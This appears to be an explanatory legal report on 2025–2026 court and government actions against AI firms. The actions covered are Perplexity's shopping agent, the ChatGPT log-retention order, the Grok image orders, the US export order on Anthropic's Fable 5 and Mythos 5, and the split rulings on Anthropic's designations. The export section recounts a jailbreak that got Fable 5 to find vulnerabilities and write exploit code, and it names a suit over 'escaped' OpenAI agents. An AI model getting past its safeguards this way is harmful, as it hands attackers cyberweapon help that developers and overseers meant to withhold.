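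Lawsuits nevertheless supplied much of the evidence that created the other pressures. The Raines' complaint quoted Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, journalists reported them, and his father and Garcia testified at the Senate hearing. Litigation therefore probably sped up the changes at Character Technologies and OpenAI, but did not determine what they were. For example, the Raines want OpenAI to verify every user's age, but OpenAI estimates age, partly from how people use ChatGPT, and lets adults prove their age if the estimate is wrong.

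A judge directly limited an alleged stalker's use of ChatGPT with an order that kept OpenAI from simply restoring his access.

### An order against a shopping agent

Judges have also issued orders about the products themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised the assistant as a human shopper to get past Amazon's defenses. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising.

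On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in northern California barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. But the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), so the ban had little or no effect on shoppers.

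The Ninth Circuit then threw out the injunction on August 4. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, and on a similar California law. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the shopper's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool, so Perplexity was probably not breaking either law.

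The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place.

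The appeal ruling may influence the design of AI agents more than the original order did. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result depended on how Comet works. If an agent contacts a website's servers directly, or its developer controls it more closely, the developer might still be liable. Developers therefore have a legal reason to run agents through customers' own computers. The decision does not prevent Amazon from suing over its terms of service.

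The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief opposing Amazon's interpretation of the hacking laws, called the result a win for "user control" and for researchers and journalists who study online platforms. The result was a setback for anyone who wants courts to restrain AI agents. A trial judge imposed a limit on a deployed agent within months, but an appeals court removed it before it had much effect.

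### Conversations that OpenAI could not delete

An order in *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI affected far more people. OpenAI normally deletes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after a user removes it. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan told the company to keep output logs it would otherwise delete, because the news organizations suing it wanted them as evidence. The order covered consumer versions of ChatGPT but not ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses.

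OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users, but it complied and stored the logs separately. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. The two sides later agreed to end the requirement, and Judge Wang lifted it for most new conversations from September 26, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

The order requiring OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations is the clearest example of a court changing how an AI company operates, since OpenAI would otherwise have deleted them. But the order concerned evidence, so it did not change what ChatGPT would say or what anyone could do with it. It also took away a privacy protection that users had been promised.

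### Foreign orders on Grok's image tool

A Dutch court ordered xAI to stop its AI system, Grok, from producing sexual abuse content. xAI launched an image-editing feature for Grok on December 29, 2025, and people soon used it to undress women and children in photographs. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that fights online sexual abuse, sued because it concluded that regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026).

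On March 26, 2026, the Amsterdam District Court prohibited xAI and Grok from generating or distributing sexual images that undress people without their explicit permission, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images*. The ban also covered child sexual abuse material. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge prohibited X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as people could still use it to make the illegal images, and required written proof of compliance. Each company that disobeyed would owe €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026).

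The order protects people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, argues that the order applies worldwide in practice because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. xAI could try to satisfy the court with a narrower measure, but the simplest way to comply would be to remove the function everywhere.

In January, before the ruling, several governments had opened investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and X then restricted the editing of real people's photographs to show them in revealing clothing. The Dutch judge evidently did not think restrictions like this were enough. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much more xAI did because of the order, since the written proof goes to Offlimits. The ruling is also provisional because it came from summary proceedings, and the companies could appeal it or contest the claim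 in a full case.

A British case seeks a similar remedy. Users prompted Grok to make sexualized images of Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, after she had criticized Musk and Grok. In June she sued xAI in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July she asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Such an order would require xAI to change the product, whereas it could pay damages and leave Grok as it was.

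In the United States, litigation has so far loosened restrictions on AI tools that make "nudified" photos. An appeals court suspended Minnesota's ban after xAI sued, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

### Which limits courts have moved

Court orders have had the clearest effect when they concerned a specific act that somebody could check. OpenAI could comply by keeping its logs, and federal agencies could comply by no longer enforcing Trump's ban. Lawsuits over suicides probably led companies to protect minors sooner, though the companies chose the details. Litigation has had much less effect on the military's use of AI. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from companies that appear to have accepted the clause Anthropic refused.

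No court has yet ordered a developer to change, withhold or retrain a frontier model because it might cause a catastrophe. The two suits that come closest, California's over OpenAI's escaped agents and Public Citizen's against five developers, began only in November.

The Dutch order on Grok suggests one way a court could act on a more dangerous capability. The judge barred X from offering Grok while people could still make the prohibited images with it, without telling xAI how to redesign the system. A court could similarly bar a developer from offering a model while testers could still get it to explain how to make a biological weapon. But users often find ways around a model's safeguards, so a developer might be unable to meet that condition. The order would then keep the model off the market even for harmless uses, so a judge would have to be confident about the danger before issuing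 it.

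## Can courts act in time? Export controls and the pace of lawsuits

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, without asking a judge, to cut off all foreign nationals from two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company disabled both models worldwide that evening because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. One customer sued, but the department withdrew the order after 18 days, before any judge had ruled on it.

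### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Both use the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to share powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

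On Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a "national security threat," according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access to both, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

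Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, writing that the talks had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

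### What the jailbreak exposed

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its warning carried more weight than a rival's would have.

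Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he offered no evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon," and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging" Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

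Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) presents the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

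Anyone with the Amazon report could check this claim by trying the same task on the older models, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it. If the claim is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the shutdown denied them. But officials also had reason to worry about what else the technique might unlock, because only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5. Officials made that judgment within hours, and Anthropic published its full comparison on June 30.

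At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said that no interagency review preceded the letter and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, and that such evaluation was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why there was an emergency, although they may have reached that view after June 12.

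The episode led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. The government obtained this change by withholding permission, and the company chose the technical fix.

### How a letter becomes a ban

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls items by putting them on a public list. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic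 “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS has regularly used such letters to stop semiconductor sales to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's own country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This is why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California, unless they were lawful permanent residents. Lutnick required a license for any transfer to a foreign person "wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce also treated the use of Claude over the internet as a transfer of the model.

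Lutnick relied partly on Section 4817 of the act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. Lutnick also cited a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. The order went much further and covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement.

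Another difficulty is that Section 4817 applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. Kessler's testimony would have helped a challenger on this point. The government could have answered that BIS asked for public comment on emerging technologies in 2018 and named AI as a candidate. But BIS had not identified these models or access to them.

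### Is using a model an export?

Fable's users exchange text with Anthropic's servers but never receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let them run their own copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the definition of deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

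BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies still rely on them, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Critics of the order infer that BIS lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about existing law.

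The government's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this, so it would struggle to argue that access gives nothing away. Harvard Law Review answers that distillation should not turn access into a controlled release, because the slow reconstruction of source code does not turn object code into one.

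Rozenshtein describes another legal theory for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory fits the danger better than one about access, but it covers only dangerous answers, while the order blocked every use of the model, including help with a spreadsheet. To justify that, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

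### What a judge could still review

Anthropic won in California partly because the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) let Judge Lin examine the government's reasons. But Congress exempted functions under the export control law, with narrow exceptions, from "sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5" (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Sections 553 to 559 contain the APA's rules on public comment and hearings, and sections 701 to 706 provide for judicial review, including the power to set aside arbitrary and capricious decisions. A company therefore cannot use the APA to challenge an export letter on the grounds that the department ignored evidence or gave no reasons.

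Constitutional claims against export orders probably survive. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a fired CIA employee could bring constitutional claims even though he could not get review under the APA, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. Anthropic could have alleged retaliation again, since Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the Amazon report gave officials a reason unrelated to the company's opinions, which they had lacked when they designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

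A challenger can also claim that an official acted *ultra vires*, or beyond any power Congress granted. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared this claim to a "Hail Mary pass" and confined it to cases in which an agency acts entirely outside its powers and violates a specific prohibition. A challenger might win an ordinary APA case on the doubts about whether remote access is an export and still not meet this standard. The remaining option is to disobey and contest the fine, since § 4821 preserves a formal hearing on civil penalties, but a company that did so would risk criminal prosecution.

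### The encryption cases of the 1990s

Export controls on software have reached the courts before. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption programs as weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish one he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995. Four years later, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that encryption source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. The panel struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case en banc and withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the full court could decide, so *Bernstein* left no binding appellate precedent.

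Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

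The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Bernstein's suit and argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. But the cases fit Claude poorly, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code for others to read, while Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret. The export order did not stop Anthropic from publishing anything. Nobody can read weights as an explanation of an idea, so weights resemble object code, which the *Bernstein* panel declined to rule on.

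The precedents would be more useful to a developer that releases its weights for anyone to download. The export regulations already exempt widely disseminated software. Anthropic could plausibly have used the exemption, according to Harvard Law Review, but people could use Fable 5 only through Anthropic and its partners and never obtained a copy.

With a hosted model, the stronger free speech argument is about the model's answers. Users have a right to receive information, and requiring a license before a Canadian may ask Claude a question about history looks like a prior restraint. No appeals court has settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. Even if it is, the government could cite *Junger* to argue that working exploit code deserves less protection than an essay about hacking.

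### The suit that Legion filed and then dropped

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case management software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction while the case continued.

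Legion had a concrete injury, so it probably had standing. Its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" was less convincing, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it became unavailable, and Anthropic's other models remained available. Legion also argued that the models counted as "informational materials," which Congress exempts from sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Lutnick had not relied on that statute, so the exemption might not have applied.

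Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Legion could have tried to continue, because courts may decide a finished dispute if it was too short to litigate and the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. Commerce had reserved the power to restore the controls, which would have helped Legion argue that the dispute could recur. But a small company whose software works again has little reason to pay for an appeal over a legal principle.

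### Why Anthropic negotiated

Anthropic already had two cases against the government but did not file a third over the export order. On June 12 it called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. It later thanked the administration for its "partnership." HSF Kramer concludes that the company chose cooperation over a court challenge, and suggests that other companies may also get faster and better results that way.

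The company had other likely reasons. Section 4821 ruled out the kind of claim that had worked best against the Department of War. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and a long fight over its newest products could have frightened investors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that month that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, including in cybersecurity. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that Amazon's finding roughly matched this description and could have weakened Anthropic's case. Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, which the company said the order lacked.

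In February the government had told Anthropic to remove safety limits, but in June it wanted stronger ones. Anthropic could agree to a better filter without giving up anything it had publicly defended.

Negotiation was probably at least as fast as a lawsuit would have been. If Anthropic had sued over the export order on June 12 and the judge had taken 17 days to rule, as Judge Lin did in March, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before Lutnick withdrew the controls. For Legion, the same pace would have meant a ruling on July 10. A judge could have issued a temporary restraining order within days, but would have had to override a national security decision before hearing much evidence.

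The settlement left the legal question open, and the threat now influences other developers. Kessler told the House committee that developers who skip the executive order's voluntary process now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. In late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

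### How long each channel took

The table compares the export order with two kinds of lawsuit and two statutes. Time runs from the day a lawsuit was filed or a statute was formally proposed.

| Channel | Start | First major decision | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12, 2026 | Models offline the same day | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Anthropic's suit in California | March 9, 2026 | Injunction after 17 days | Judgment after 171 days |
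| Anthropic's petition in the D.C. Circuit | March 9, 2026 | Stay refused after 30 days | Decision after 200 days |
| Garcia's suit against Character Technologies | October 2024 | Most claims survived after about 7 months | Settlement after about 14 months |
| SB 53 (California) | January 2025 | Signed after about 9 months | In force after about 12 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | Rules applied after about 51 months | Fines possible after about 63 months |

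These starting points make some channels look faster than they were and others slower. California's governor vetoed a broader bill before SB 53, and it took almost two years to get from that bill's introduction to a law in force. The EU's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them later, so 51 months overstates the time those rules needed. Statutes also apply to every covered company once they take effect, while each new court dispute starts again from the complaint.

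Courts ruled on requests for urgent relief at very different speeds. Judge Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudified" photos 39 days after xAI sued, and the Eighth Circuit suspended the ban 28 days later. Judge Bernal took 65 days to refuse an injunction against California's training-data law. Amazon waited about four months for its order against Perplexity. Anthropic's final judgment came much sooner than a typical civil case reaches trial, partly because the government's written record was short and Judge Lin could decide the case without a trial.

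Courts can move faster when they have to. In December 2024 TikTok asked the Supreme Court to stop a law that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices heard argument on January 10 and upheld the law a week later, 32 days after the request and two days before the ban took effect. President Trump then declined to enforce it. The D.C. Circuit also moved quickly at first in Anthropic's case, hearing argument after 71 days, but it took another 129 days to decide, partly because the judges asked for more briefs.

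Developers release models faster than most of these cases end. To assess the Amazon report, Anthropic tested three successive versions of its Opus model and two of OpenAI's recent GPT models alongside Fable 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that, before the month ended, OpenAI had begun a limited release of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic had launched Sonnet 5. Anthropic had not yet released Fable 5 when it sued the Department of War in March. By the August judgment, it had released the model, withdrawn it and brought it back.

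How much delay matters depends on what the judge is deciding. A finding that one jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor would lose most of its value with the next version, but a ruling on whether remote access counts as an export would apply to every later model. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" will also outlast the versions of Claude in the case record. A ruling on the extent of government power can therefore be useful even if it comes slowly, but Legion's case ended without one.

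### Why the interim ruling matters most

For the company or customer in court, the ruling that matters most is usually the early one on whether a restriction stays in force while the case runs. Judge Richard Posner reduced that choice to a formula in a 1986 case about hospital supplies. If *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win, a judge should grant a preliminary injunction when

*P × harm to the plaintiff without it > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant with it.*

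Suppose a judge thinks an export order has a 70 percent chance of being unlawful and will cost a customer $5 million before the final ruling. The expected harm from wrongly leaving the order in place is 70 percent of $5 million, or $3.5 million. Suppose also that leaving the model available creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion cyberattack, an expected loss of $10 million. The order has a 30 percent chance of being lawful, so the expected harm from wrongly blocking it is $3 million, and the judge should block it. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100, that harm rises to $30 million, and the judge should leave the order in place even though it is probably unlawful.

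Most judges apply the four-factor test without doing such calculations, but their decisions also depend heavily on an estimate of danger that comes mainly from the government, sometimes from secret evidence. A judge can count the losses of all the model's users under the public interest factor, which would weigh against the government. The D.C. Circuit gave priority to the government's side of the balance when it refused a stay in April.

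In practice, that refusal decided the outcome. The designation stayed in force for all 200 days of the case, and by the end the Department of War had nearly finished replacing Claude. If Anthropic had won on September 25, it could have competed for new contracts, but it would have had to win back customers who had already switched. In California, the injunction took effect in early April and protected the company for 147 of the 171 days before judgment. The August ruling made the protection permanent, but the agencies had already been following similar terms since April.

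Judges make these early rulings when they know least about the facts. Judge Lin's March findings held up in August after both sides had added to the record, partly because Anthropic knew how its own system worked and could correct the Department's mistake about shutting Claude off remotely. Legion could describe its lost work, but it had no inside knowledge of the jailbreak and could not have shown whether the danger was real. If a developer chooses not to fight an export order, the order may therefore reach a judge only through customers who cannot contest its factual basis.

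If the jailbreak had given attackers the full abilities of Mythos 5, though, an injunction restoring Fable 5 could have allowed damage that no later ruling would undo. This is a good reason to let officials act first in an emergency, but not to let their decision stand indefinitely without review. Under the federal rules, a restraining order issued without notice to the other side can last no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, applied "until further notice." Congress could put a similar time limit on "is informed" letters and require the department to defend any extension before a judge.

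## Do courts give consistent answers?

The two rulings on Anthropic are the clearest test of whether courts decide similar AI disputes alike. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin struck down one of the Department of War's designations of the company as a supply chain risk. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other. Secretary Hegseth had signed both on March 3, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on Claude, and the Department defended them with largely the same memorandum. As a result, civilian agencies may buy Claude, but contractors may not use it in their work for the Department.

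### Two statutes with different definitions

Part of the difference comes from the two statutes themselves, which Congress wrote seven years apart. It passed the older one, Section 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
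| Broadest act covered | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required before exclusion, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation vacated | Designation upheld |

The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it did not disagree with the California court's reading of Section 3252, so the two rulings don't conflict over what the statutes mean. A law about anyone who manipulates a product can cover a company that openly restricts its own product, even if a law about adversaries does not.

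The judges used different methods. Judge Lin and Judge Henderson read the key verbs in light of the hostile acts listed beside them, while the majority used dictionary definitions. Even under those definitions, the word "adversary" would have made Section 3252 the narrower law.

This kind of consistency does little to help a developer. The statutes overlap when the Department buys information technology for a national security system, so a secretary who cannot meet the narrower definition can use the broader one. Hegseth used both statutes on the same day.

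### Why no single court heard the whole dispute

When Congress gives one court exclusive review of a statute, it usually does so to give the statute one meaning nationwide. Section 4713 now has one meaning, at least until the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court changes it. But exclusive review split the Anthropic dispute between two courts. Judge Lin could not review the exclusion under Section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California, so neither court had to follow the other.

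Issue preclusion sometimes prevents federal courts from reaching contradictory findings. A party that has litigated a question to a final judgment normally cannot reopen it against the same opponent. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the federal government in *United States v. Stauffer Chemical* (1984). Judge Lin's judgment came first, so Anthropic had some basis to argue that she had settled why officials acted. However, the doctrine covers only identical questions, and the government maintained that the two designations were separate actions. The government will face the same difficulty if it tries to use the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic in California.

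### Deference and the facts the courts shared

The courts' results differed more than their views of the facts. According to Judge Lin's August opinion, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the only concern specific to Anthropic was distrust of the company. The D.C. Circuit majority also relied mainly on distrust, specifically over what Anthropic might train into the next version of Claude.

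The judges disagreed about the possibility that Anthropic might manipulate Claude. Judge Lin did not consider it urgent, while the majority saw a lasting risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Katsas's conclusion that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design."

The statutes explain some of this difference in deference. Under a law about what "any person" might do, officials have to predict behavior, and judges rarely overrule security predictions. Officials applying a law about adversaries need some reason to think that the supplier is one. Judge Lin wrote that she would have ruled the same way "even according maximum deference," because nothing suggested that Anthropic planned covert sabotage.

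Deference explains much less about the constitutional claims, because military expertise, though useful for assessing threats, doesn't help a court decide whether an official acted to punish speech. At the July hearing, Judge Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no. She took this as a sign of how far the government's argument from distrust could reach.

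### The real conflict over motive

The First Amendment rulings can be partly reconciled because the courts reviewed different actions. Judge Lin reviewed President Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post on X, and the Section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under Section 4713. Officials could have wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and still have had an ordinary purchasing reason for that narrower exclusion.

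Judge Lin found that Hegseth would not have acted without Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that he acted because the company refused a contract term. Under the usual causation test for retaliation, these findings cannot both be right about the same decision. They concern separate designations, but Hegseth signed both on the same day, so it is hard to believe he had a different motive for each.

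Neither court heard Hegseth testify about his reasons. Judge Lin ruled on summary judgment, using documents and sworn statements, and the D.C. Circuit ruled directly on the agency's file. At a trial, lawyers could test the officials' explanations through cross-examination, but a trial would take much longer.

### The real conflict over notice

The conflict over due process is partly within the D.C. Circuit. On August 18, a different panel of that court ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. Judge Bradley Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, applied the circuit's rule that the government must give notice and a chance to reply before making a national security designation.

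The Department argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to China, for example by moving assets into new firms. Judge Garcia answered that the Department had not explained how a publicly traded company that already knew it was under suspicion would do this. The Department also called the error harmless because Hesai had identified no evidence that would have changed the result. The panel refused to assume that a reply from Hesai would have made no difference.

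Judge Lin, who did not have to follow D.C. Circuit precedent, saw "no principled basis" for treating Anthropic differently. The D.C. Circuit panel in Anthropic's case excused the missing notice about five weeks after *Hesai*, even though it had to follow the circuit's precedent.

Unlike in *Hesai*, the majority knew that Hegseth had received Anthropic's reply and refused to change his mind, so the judges did not have to guess how he would have responded to it. The distinction is real, but it fits poorly with the reason for the rule. In an earlier case about an Iranian opposition group, the D.C. Circuit held that a chance to submit evidence was not enough when the group could not rebut the government's file before the decision became final. Anthropic first saw the Department's evidence after the company's exclusion had taken effect.

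A Chinese company received a stronger ruling on notice than an American one. The difference was smaller in practice because the *Hesai* panel left the company on the list while the Department corrected its procedure.

### Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list

Lawsuits by Chinese companies give more examples of how judges treat the Pentagon's blacklists. In early 2021 Xiaomi, a phone maker, and Luokung, a mapping company, challenged an older list that barred Americans from investing in them. The Pentagon's evidence against Xiaomi was largely the company's work on 5G and AI and an award that the Chinese government had given its founder. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington found the evidence inadequate and blocked both listings. Hesai, DJI and WuXi AppTec later challenged the current list, which Congress created in Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law. The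 Pentagon cannot contract with companies on that list.

| Company | Trial court | Appeal | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Won an injunction, March 2021 | None decided | Removed from the list in May 2021 |
| Luokung | Won an injunction, May 2021 | None decided | Listing blocked |
| Hesai | Lost, 2025 | Won on due process, August 2026 | Still listed, but entitled to a hearing on paper |
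| DJI | Lost, 2025 | Won on one of four arguments, August 2026 | Still listed while the case continues |
| WuXi AppTec | Won a preliminary injunction, August 2026 | None reported | Department may not enforce the listing for now |

Judge Contreras decided both of the 2021 cases, and Judge Paul Friedman decided against both Hesai and DJI in 2025. Courts assign most cases at random, so the outcomes may have depended on the judge. But the judges also applied different statutes to different evidence. In WuXi AppTec's case, Chief Judge James Boasberg found factual problems with all three of the Department's reasons, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

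The evidence against DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, was stronger. A Chinese planning agency with military ties had recognized it as a "National Enterprise Technology Center," one of 1,636 at the time, and a news article described subsidies for such centers. DJI replied that the article did not prove it had received any. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia accepted the Department's inference that DJI had received subsidies, because courts require only evidence that a reasonable person might find adequate. He ruled for DJI on a separate point, because the Department had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defense industry and the public file did not support that finding. A DJI spokesperson called the ruling "a significant step toward correcting an unjustified designation" (DealStreetAsia, *Chinese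 drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*).

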